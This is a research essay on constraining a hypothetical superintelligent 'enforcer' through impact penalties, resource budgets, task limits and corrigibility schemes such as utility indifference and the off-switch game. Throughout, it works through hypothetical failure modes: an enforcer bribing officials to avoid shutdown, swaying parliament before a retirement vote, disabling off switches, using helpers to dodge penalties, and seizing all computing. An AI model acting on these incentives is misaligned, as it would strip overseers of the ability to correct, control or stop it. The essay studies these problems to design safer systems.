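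*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that still maximizes expected reward but avoids unfamiliar schemes. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it assigns some probability to a very large loss, −L. After a long run of high rewards, an unfamiliar scheme can add little to the reward it expects but could reduce it a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its usual behaviour earns 0.9, and that it gives a new scheme a 999 in 1,000 chance of earning 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000. The scheme's expected reward is 0.999 − 1, or slightly below zero, so the agent keeps to its usual behaviour. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

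Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. They also prove that while the agent is acting on its own, it will not cause any event that has a simple description and can be checked by a computer unless a mentor has caused such an event before. If "an AI system controls a chip factory" is simple enough, the enforcer would not be the first to take one over on its own initiative. This guarantee is closer to what people want from an enforcer than a limit on average shortfall. But it would no longer cover factories if a mentor had once taken one over in an emergency. The builders would also still need mentors who knew how to police the world without expanding their own power.

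Other recent work changes what a mild optimizer aims at. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that favours outcomes that leave people with more power, without strictly maximizing it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by how well they could achieve each of their possible goals, and counts all those goals alike. By that measure, losing the ability to build a rival superintelligence reduces a person's power as much as losing any other ability to do something equally achievable. An enforcer with this objective would therefore have a reason to police sparingly, and would have a reason to prevent a violation only if the violation would reduce people's power more than preventing it would.

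## Limiting the enforcer's task, resources and side effects

An enforcer that optimizes mildly still has a job that never ends. Yudkowsky's task-directed AI would be given only jobs it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment that he helped write, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

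The entry's example is the broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, which has to fill a cauldron. Suppose it scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal is bounded in space and time, but a maximizing broomstick would still flood the workshop because it can never be quite sure that the cauldron is full, just as Bostrom's agent can never be quite sure of its paperclip count. The entry turns the goal into a task by making the broomstick a satisficer, which carries out one plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success and then stops. The satisficer could still flood the workshop along the way, or destroy the world after 1 pm, so a limited goal also needs limits on effort and side effects.

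Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts an AI that carries out a series of orders with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AI can ask its users when an order is unclear, and its builders can limit its powers to those its tasks require. An AI enforcer is a Sovereign under this classification, even if its goal can be stated in one line.

### Turning a ban into tasks

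A ban on building a rival superintelligence covers the whole world and has no end date, but the enforcer's builders could replace it with thousands of limited tasks. For example, they could order an AI to inspect one data centre by Friday, using a fixed amount of computing power, and report what it finds. The AI would then have no reason to stop anyone from building a rival the following week.

Someone would still have to decide which orders to give. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one participant explains that a task-directed AI leaves long-range forecasting to people. Another objects that the system will soon become impractical if people must take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. This is a serious problem for enforcement, because violators could finish a hidden project while people were still choosing the next site to inspect.

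The entry also warns of moral hazard. A Sovereign's builders are tempted to misuse it mainly during development, but a task-directed AI's users are tempted for as long as they use it. A government could use a system that will search any building on command for many purposes besides stopping a rival superintelligence. Limiting the AI to assigned tasks may therefore keep it from expanding its own power while making it easier for its users to expand theirs.

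It is unclear how far builders can limit an enforcer before it becomes useless. *Relevant limited AI* calls it an open problem to propose an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but still useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. It considers a system that may only output mathematical proofs, which a simple program checks and then discards. This system would have very little power, but it could not stop anyone from making a virus.

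### Budgets, expiry dates and divided services

The most direct way to limit the enforcer's footprint is a resource budget. If the enforcer in the earlier model may hold at most five units, it will hold five, and the yearly chance of a violation will be about 0.3 percent. The budget has to cover everything the enforcer holds, because if the builders instead allow five new units a year and the units last, it will hold 50 after ten years. A limit on what governments give the enforcer would not cover resources it earned itself, and Neyman would let the night watchman earn its own. Influence, such as a hold over ministers, is even harder to count. A budget large enough for today's violators may also be too small for later ones.

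An expiry date also limits the enforcer's footprint, provided that the mandate sets an acceptable level of risk. In the model, keeping the total risk at 1 percent takes 11 units for a 200-year mandate but only 6.6 for a ten-year one. But twenty consecutive ten-year mandates, each with a 1 percent risk, carry an 18 percent chance of at least one violation in 200 years. Without a risk limit, an expiry date limits the footprint much less, because a maximizer would still take every useful resource before the deadline. It might also act recklessly near the end. For example, an enforcer that cared only about the next ten years could ruin every chip factory on Earth in the ninth year.

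Goertzel calls his 200-year limit a "somewhat arbitrary number". He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his Nanny must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, so its robots and surveillance systems could pass intact to that AI. Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen next, which he considers the whole point, since people would have had two centuries to work it out.

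*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets no expiry date for the system's mandate. The world's major powers could change the system's duties or retire it by consensus. Neyman would not name those powers in the rules, since the United States and China might not matter in 100 years. Because retirement requires consensus, any major power that benefits from the night watchman could keep it running. If the mandate instead expired every ten years unless the powers renewed it by consensus, any one of them could end it.

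Builders could also divide the work among narrow systems. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015; MDL stands for minimum description length) describes how people might do this with superintelligent systems whose workings nobody understands. They would first have an AI write the most compact program that could still learn. This should strip out vocabulary, facts and plans about the outside world, which a learner doesn't need. They would then teach each copy one specialty, control what information it received, and link the specialists. Each specialist would work on assigned problems with assigned resources and deliver answers.

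A specialist AI that recognised the genes of dangerous viruses would not need to know anything about politics, so it could hardly plan a coup. But one that looked for people in hiding would have to understand organisations, motives and deception, which a plotter also needs to understand. Drexler warns that people could build a risky system out of safe components. Linking the virus specialist and the people-finder to a fleet of robots, for example, would create most of an enforcer.

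Dividing the task among several enforcers can even increase their total footprint, since each may need equipment that a single enforcer could use against several prohibited acts. The enforcers might also obstruct each other. Neyman asks what would happen if an American night watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and a Chinese one tried to stop the American one from intervening, but leaves the question open. If nobody had settled it in advance, each system would have a reason to become stronger than the other.

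### Charging the enforcer for its impact

Budgets and deadlines limit the resources and time an enforcer may use. An impact penalty discourages it from affecting the rest of the world. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as getting an AI to do its job and "do nothing else". They review earlier proposals and find that low impact is hard to formalize.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the total score

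U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the goal, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that success can't make up for unlimited impact. To measure R, they suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R could then be the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI would find it hard to gain great power without disturbing some of them.

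Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, they compare how easily the agent could reach it now with how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state. The penalty is the average reduction over all states, with any increase counted as zero. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

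The third proposal, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

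and the agent's reward is

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*),

where R is now the reward for the task itself and SCALE is the sum of all the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅). Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two auxiliary goals, which would be worth 4 and 6 to the agent if it did nothing. An action that changed these values to 5 and 3 would have a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4 and a scale of 10. If λ is 0.67, the action costs the agent about 0.27 points.

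Turner and colleagues tested this in five tiny grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals and λ at 0.67. The agent got 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing a side effect, though it couldn't see the penalty. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests, while the full version of the new method passed all five. A simpler version that learned by trial and error could avoid side effects with as few as five auxiliary goals. With λ above 1, that version never finished its task, because reaching the goal square would have ended the run and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals.

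An agent trained with a variant that penalized only losses of ability disabled the off switch, because staying on is a gain compared with being off and so wasn't penalized. The full method also penalizes gains. It would penalize an enforcer for building a computer on an asteroid, because the computer would help with almost any auxiliary goal. Neither side constraints nor an instruction to interfere as little as possible would discourage the enforcer from building it.

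But the penalty concerns what the agent itself can do, and an enforcer could take a great deal of power from other people without its own abilities changing much. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that AI assistants may reduce a bystander's influence over events in ways that measures based on outcomes or reachable states miss. Rewarding an AI for the power people have would address this more directly, although *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* warns that such an AI might sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

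### When success counts as a side effect

An enforcer's job is to change what others can do. If somebody would otherwise have built a rival superintelligence, stopping them may be the largest impact anyone has ever had. An impact penalty can therefore penalize the enforcer for doing its job. The size of the penalty depends on the baseline against which impact is measured.

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square, but it took the dish off the belt, because once somebody ate the sushi the world could not return to its starting state. An enforcer with this baseline would not be penalized for keeping a rival from coming into existence, but it would be penalized whenever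 anyone changed the world irreversibly. It would therefore have a reason to prevent new inventions, new cities and perhaps new governments, which would give it far more to control than its narrow mandate did.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. This baseline removes the AI's reason to interfere with everyone else, but it also penalizes the AI for succeeding at any task with large effects. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a single low-impact AI would not help aim a laser at it because saving the planet is a very large impact. Stopping a rival superintelligence would also be a very large impact, so a single low-impact enforcer would not help with that either.

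The same baseline can also make an agent undo its work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact, and it put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. An enforcer rewarded for each plot it stopped might likewise let the plotters go afterward. It would have less reason to do so if its goal also penalized the violation they later committed.

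A third baseline, used by Turner and colleagues, is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has no reason to undo the change later, and it can leave other people's changes alone. But suppose a violator is about to finish a superintelligence that would take control of the world. If the enforcer does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve most of its auxiliary goals. Stopping the violator therefore makes an enormous difference to the enforcer's abilities, and the penalty is large for the same reason that it is large when an agent disables its off switch.

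This baseline can also leave real harm unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Because the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the AI receives no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if doing nothing would let a virus kill everyone in a district, an enforcer that killed them itself would receive little or no penalty under a measure that counted only losses.

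Builders might try to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI gives advice on shares, and its owners announce a year later that the advice made them rich. The penalty compares this world with one in which random advice happened to make them rich, so their wealth doesn't count as an impact. An enforcer's builders could similarly compare its world with one that had no enforcer but in which nobody happened to break the ban. The penalty would then count the enforcer's cameras and seized factories, but not the absence of a rival.

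This seems to be the best of the available repairs, but it requires a short mandate. Armstrong and Levinstein want the lucky outcome to be reasonably likely without the AI, so that the comparison is with an ordinary world. In the earlier model, the chance of avoiding a violation without an enforcer is 35 percent over ten years, but less than one in a billion over 200 years. If nobody built a superintelligence for 200 years with no enforcer to stop them, civilization might well have collapsed. Compared with that world, a collapse caused by the enforcer would incur very little penalty.

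### How much weight to give the penalty

An invented example shows how much the choice of plan depends on λ. An enforcer meant to prevent a rival superintelligence must choose between acting only on reports, inspecting all large computing sites, and running all the world's computing itself. Each plan gets a penalty of 100 times its chance of failure, plus λ times its impact. The enforcer picks the plan with the lowest total penalty.

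| Plan | Failure cost | Impact | Total if λ = 10 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on reports | 20 | 1 | **30** | 21 | 20.1 |
| Inspect large computing sites | 5 | 4 | 45 | **9** | 5.4 |
| Run all computing | 0.1 | 50 | 500.1 | 50.1 | **5.1** |

The enforcer acts on reports if λ is 10, inspects sites if λ is 1, and takes over all computing if λ is 0.1. The last choice is very close, because the enforcer takes over only when λ is below about 0.107. Builders could also cause a takeover without changing λ. If they decided that a rival superintelligence was ten times as bad as they had thought, all the penalties for failure would rise tenfold, and an enforcer with λ at 1 would take over all computing.

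The table doesn't count the enforcer's success as impact. Suppose that doing nothing has a failure cost of 60 and no impact, and that a plan's impact rises by one point for each point it takes off the failure cost. The impact is then 41 for acting on reports, 59 for inspecting sites and 109.9 for running all computing. With λ at 1, these plans total 61, 64 and 110, while doing nothing totals 60, so the enforcer prefers to do nothing.

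Builders could lower λ until the enforcer started to work. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this is dangerous, because people might reduce λ a million times with no effect and then skip past the safe range on the next step. There may be no safe range. The example has one, but the penalty for success makes it much narrower. Without the penalty, the enforcer picks one of the two milder plans if λ is between about 0.11 and 40. With it, λ has to be between about 0.10 and 0.98.

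*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes adjusting λ automatically, raising it after failures and lowering it after safe actions until failures occur at a chosen rate. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An enforcer deals almost entirely with such catastrophes, and its builders may not live to learn from the first failure.

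Language models show a similar trade-off on a much smaller scale. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that did favours for one another. Some of these favours could harm an absent team. A penalty for that harm reduced the share of these "trap" favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. Feedback about the later effects of their actions seemed to help them find safer ways to grant favours. An enforcer would need that ability too, because otherwise the easiest way for it to do less harm would be to enforce less.

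### Acting through a helper

When Mickey Mouse tries to destroy the broomstick, it repairs itself and builds helpers that carry on pouring water. An enforcer could use helpers to get around an impact penalty, much as it could get around a limit on resources. For example, it might spend one step creating a helper system that seizes the chip factories over the next year. With a stepwise baseline, the helper would still seize the factories if the enforcer did nothing after that first step, so the penalty would not count the seizure unless it had already done so when the enforcer created the helper.

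Designers can add up the future consequences of each action when calculating the penalty. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked nine steps ahead, so a helper that waited ten steps before acting would have escaped the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare all future steps, but their calculation needs an accurate model of what will happen, and no enforcer will have one for the whole world.

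Even with perfect foresight, attainable utility preservation might barely penalize the enforcer for building the helper. Suppose the helper guards the factories against everyone and refuses any other request, including the enforcer's. The enforcer would then be about as able to achieve its auxiliary goals as before, so its penalty could be small even though people would have lost the factories.

The enforcer could instead build a helper with its own impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting an AI learn what low impact means in one situation and pass the concept on to a helper that works in a different situation. They found it hard to rule out perverse concepts. For example, an AI might learn a rule under which nothing happens if another AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule would look like low impact as long as the other AI stayed off.

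Many low-impact systems could also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein use this effect to deflect the asteroid. They imagine two AIs, each of which cares only about worlds where the other is off. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other calculates the vertical one. Each expects the laser to miss without the other coordinate, so it counts its own answer as harmless. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the planet. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other working.

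Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, to keep the effects of other groups of AIs from adding up in harmful ways. They call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems remain. An enforcer could not use this patch if its job was to watch for other AIs.

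## Making the enforcer accept correction and shutdown

Budgets, deadlines and impact penalties are meant to keep the enforcer from gaining much power. Another approach is to let it have a lot of power, as long as its overseers can shrink it, change it or switch it off. Many countries have armies that could overthrow their governments, and people put up with this because the armies obey civilian orders, including orders to disband. An enforcer that watched every data centre on Earth might be tolerable if it obeyed its overseers in the same way.

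But a pure enforcer has a reason to disobey an order to stand down, so its builders would have to make it corrigible. A corrigible AI lets authorized overseers correct it, modify it and shut it down, without resisting or steering them.

### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself and builds other systems, which must be corrigible too. This last requirement matters a great deal for an enforcer because it might run thousands of drones, inspection programs and copies of itself, and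 switching off the original would achieve little if all the others carried on.

Making the system unsure of its own goal, so that it listens to people who know better, would not necessarily make it accept correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose builders expect to be able to stop it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

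Builders might instead penalize the system whenever it deceives people or blocks the shutdown button. But a system that still gained from misleading its programmers would look for ways to influence them that didn't count as deception. In the week before a vote on its retirement, for example, an enforcer with this penalty might send parliament an accurate and alarming account of every plot it had foiled. Soares and colleagues would prefer a system that never had an incentive to mislead its programmers.

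To study the problem in miniature, they consider a maximizer with a shutdown button and look for a way of scoring its actions that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
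5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

### Making the enforcer indifferent

In a made-up example, an enforcer expects 99 points if it keeps running, because it has a 99 percent chance of preventing all violations. Its builders give it 60 points if it shuts down when someone presses a button. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will press the button, the enforcer expects 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1 points. Bribing the officials who control the button would use up resources worth one point but remove the risk of shutdown, so the enforcer bribes them because it then expects 98 points.

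Raising the award to 150 would give the enforcer the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something terrible to make people switch it off. An award of exactly 99 would remove both incentives, but only until the enforcer's prospects changed. If it discovered a network of hidden laboratories and its chance of success fell to 80 percent, it would rather shut down and collect the 99 points.

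Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong devised, adjusts the award automatically. Let N be the agent's score on its ordinary goal and S its score for shutting down properly. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that sees someone press the button receives

S + E[N | button not pressed] − E[S | button pressed],

where E is the average the agent expects, given what it has done so far. The second term compensates it for what it would have achieved by staying on. The third takes away what it expected to gain from shutting down. Its prospects are then equally good whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, the enforcer expects 99 points if it leaves the officials alone and 98 if it bribes them, so it leaves them alone.

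Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its ordinary score to make this more or less likely. But Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the AI want to keep the switch working even if it could rewrite itself, and this version of the technique doesn't ensure that.

The compensation covers anything the agent would lose at shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by making sure that shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy construction machines. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. An enforcer might likewise leave the stop command out of its drones if adding it would delay them by an hour. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but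 leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

The technique also makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. In another of their examples, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it watches, it expects 5 points. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 points and builds the arm.

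This would be disastrous in an enforcer. It could build a device that switched it off whenever a violation was about to succeed, which is exactly when people would need it. Its expected score would then rise from 99 to 100 points, because the button would stay unpressed only in futures without a violation.

A sensible plan to retire the enforcer when people no longer need it can also give it a reason to change their minds. Suppose the overseers promise to retire it once the danger has passed, and the danger is as likely to pass as to remain. If it kept running, the enforcer would score 100 if the danger passed and 98 if it didn't. With the promise in place, it stays on only if the danger remains, so it expects 98. If it talked the overseers out of their promise, it would expect 99.

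Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with the coin, but that the problem with the machines is harder. They can't simply require the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, which would give an enforcer another task it could never finish.

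Even defining shutdown is difficult. If a machine is halfway through putting up a building, stopping at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down might keep parts of the machine running for days. An enforcer that had confiscated a stock of dangerous viruses would have to keep the freezers cold and the doors guarded until somebody else took over, and some of what it had set up might have to stay in place after it shut down.

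*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead proposes an AI that seeks its own shutdown. If it found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues object that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems, but it looks serious for an enforcer, because the system would presumably work only to earn its shutdown, and a violator could offer to shut it down sooner.

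### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is an attempt to give an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the paper wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose an enforcer is deciding whether to close a laboratory. The laboratory is making a weapon with probability 0.6, in which case closing it is worth +10 to the overseers, or a vaccine with probability 0.4, in which case closing it is worth −20. Closing it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the enforcer switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it defers to overseers who know what the laboratory is making, they allow the closure in the first case and stop it in the second, so deferring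 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The enforcer gains from deferring because it learns from the overseers' decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human overseeing a robot always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its proposed action is good or bad.

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the enforcer is certain that closing the laboratory is worth +10, but its overseers would wrongly stop it 20 percent of the time. Deferring is worth 8 on average and acting regardless is worth 10, so it resists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which is certain what the human wants will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. They point out that refusing to defer is sometimes reasonable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give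 the toddler an off switch.

Between these cases, the result depends on how confident the enforcer is. The table assumes that the less reliable overseers choose wrongly 20 percent of the time in either direction.

| Enforcer's confidence that the closure is good | Act at once | Defer to reliable overseers | Defer to overseers who are wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
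| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the less reliable overseers, the enforcer stops deferring once it is more than about 89 percent confident. An enforcer that learned from experience would probably become more confident over the years, and so less willing to defer, even if its overseers had not become less reliable. Builders could keep it artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially if it has many options.

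A narrow mandate makes this worse. The game requires a robot that treats its instructions as evidence of what people want. A pure enforcer's goal is the prohibition itself, which its builders would have tried to state as clearly as possible. If it were unsure whether closing a laboratory would prevent a violation, it would welcome good information from its overseers. But if they wanted to spare the laboratory because they valued scientific freedom, their opinion would give it no information about how to achieve its goal.

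The overseers would also know much less than an enforcer with worldwide surveillance. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gains 3 or 5 points if it matches the system, loses 1 if old code runs on the new system, and loses 5 if new code crashes the old one.

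If the AI always asks first, the person does best by allowing code to run only on the new system, which earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point on average. They do better if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code is never very harmful. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75 points. So it is best for the AI to bypass the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what the person wants.

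Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to a human if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. An enforcer that read its overseers' correspondence would come close to knowing that much, so the surveillance that helped it catch violators would also weaken its reason to defer. Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. But giving the human more, though not all, of the AI's information sometimes makes the AI defer less.

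*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that any agent which considers its goal settled and sees no benefit in being corrected has a reason to make human override less likely, because override can only hinder it. This is true even if the goal is benevolent. Adding people's welfare to the goal may not help much, because very few people hold the power to override. If a committee of 100 oversees an enforcer on behalf of eight billion people, ruining the lives of all 100 lowers total welfare by about one part in 80 million. On Clark's assumptions, taking control of the committee is worthwhile if it improves the agent's prospects by more than that. A pure enforcer, whose goal doesn't include welfare, wouldn't count even this loss.

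Clark's most promising remedy is an agent that expects human oversight to be worth keeping because its overseers might catch its mistakes. As in the off-switch game, this requires the agent to have real doubts about itself.

### Designs that change what the enforcer wants

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference for staying on. A maximizer can rank any two futures, but Thornley's agents have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an enforcer would rather run for ten years and miss one plot than run for ten years and miss two. But it would have no preference between running for ten years and running for twenty, even if someone made the twenty-year future slightly better. So it would have no reason to bribe officials to delay its shutdown. Clark accepts that such agents fall outside the argument of *The Veto Variable*,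 which assumes that an agent can rank all its options.

An agent with no preference about when it shuts down might still choose to run longer, so its designers would also need to ensure that it never used resources to affect the timing.

Even then, an enforcer could cause trouble if it cared about what happened after its shutdown. Suppose it knows that it will run for exactly ten years. Of the ways it could spend them, it would prefer one that left behind a fleet of machines to guard the chip factories forever, because they would prevent later violations. Thornley's condition doesn't rule out this preference, since the enforcer runs for the same length of time in each case. To remove the incentive, the builders would have to define the goal so that violations after shutdown didn't count.

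*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Harms argues that any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction, so mixing corrigibility with other goals is probably a bad idea. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a version for large AI models, in which the AI's overriding objective is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control it.

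A system like this would no longer be an enforcer in the strict sense. It would prevent rival superintelligences because its principals had told it to, and would stop if they changed their minds. It would also have less reason to expand on its own initiative. Harms gives the example of an AI assistant that goes shopping for a woman called Alice and has money left over. It knows she is sad and that ice cream cheers her up. An AI that pursued her interests would buy some, but a corrigible one would not, because she hadn't asked for it. Similarly, a corrigible system would wait for its principals to order a new camera network, even if it was sure they would welcome one.

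Harms also hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers fix its remaining flaws, since corrigibility is nearly the only useful goal that doesn't lead an AI to protect itself. He has since become more doubtful. A small change to an AI's software might greatly change how corrigible it is, and making it fully corrigible might require building an almost entirely new system.

There is little evidence that Harms's proposal would work. He devised a formula for measuring corrigibility but later added a note that it had "failed catastrophically". An AI could get the highest score by obeying people only in imagined cases where their actions didn't match their values, and by ruining the world in the ordinary case where they did. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal in practice. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*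 (2025), former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that attempting it would make an early superintelligence behave any better.

Ranked objectives come with more proofs. Nayebi (2025), in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Preserve the off switch.
3. Tell the truth.
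4. Have little impact.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi's agent may never sacrifice a higher-ranked objective for a lower-ranked one, however large the gain. An agent that maximized a weighted sum of its objectives could make that trade. If keeping the off switch were worth 1,000 points and preventing a war 2,000, that agent would disable the switch to prevent the war, whereas Nayebi's would let the war happen.

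Nayebi proves that the ranked objectives can guarantee all the conditions of corrigibility, which no single unrestricted score can do. The guarantee holds in an extended version of Garber and colleagues' game, over many steps and for any helpers the agent builds. If the agent learns or plans imperfectly, its chance of failing grows in proportion to the errors rather than exponentially. Nayebi also proves that the chance of losing control stays below a limit that is less than 1, but this is a modest assurance for anyone living under an enforcer, since the limit could still be as high as 90 percent.

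A commenter on Nayebi's summary objected that such an agent would think only about its first objective, since it could nearly always make success on that objective slightly more likely. Nayebi replied that the first four objectives test the agent's next step and don't depend on predictions. For example, the agent fully satisfies the first objective by waiting for approval. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that was so short-sighted about those objectives.

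An enforcer with these priorities would be slow, since it would have to wait for approval before intercepting a missile. Overseers could approve some responses in advance, but each standing approval would give the enforcer back some discretion. The impact test also covers only one step ahead, so a helper that did its damage later might pass it.

### Telling an order from an attack

All these designs assume that whoever uses the off switch is authorized to use it. An enforcer can't assume this, because violators would also like to switch it off, and the easiest way might be to impersonate its overseers.

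Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a relevant result, although they don't discuss attackers. If the robot's uncertainty about how good its action is follows a bell curve, deferring can be best only if, on average, the human doesn't become more likely to press the switch as the action gets better. Violators don't meet that condition, because they are most eager to press the switch when the enforcer is about to do something useful.

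In the laboratory example, suppose the real overseers never make mistakes, but violators may have taken over the switch and would always press it. If the enforcer is 90 percent sure that it should close the laboratory, acting is worth 7 and deferring to the real overseers is worth 9. Deferring is still better as long as the chance that violators control the switch is below 22 percent. If the enforcer is 99 percent sure, the values are 9.7 and 9.9, and the limit falls to 2 percent. A violator could therefore make the enforcer stop deferring to its real overseers without touching the switch, by making a takeover seem plausible.

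In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that the system should resist shutdown except by agreed procedures. This is reasonable, because an enforcer that anyone could switch off would not keep the peace for long. But the rule makes self-defence one of the enforcer's duties, which gives it another reason to take most of the precautions that Omohundro expected from a self-protecting system.

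The exception for agreed procedures protects the overseers only if the enforcer recognises those procedures when people use them. Suppose a government votes to retire the enforcer a month after a disputed election, or a minister signs the order while being blackmailed. Someone has to decide whether the vote or the order is valid. Neyman suggests having a panel of people or AIs settle unclear rules, or instructing the system to simulate what such a panel would agree on. If the enforcer ran the simulation, it would be ruling on its own shutdown, and any doubt about the order would give it a reason to keep operating.

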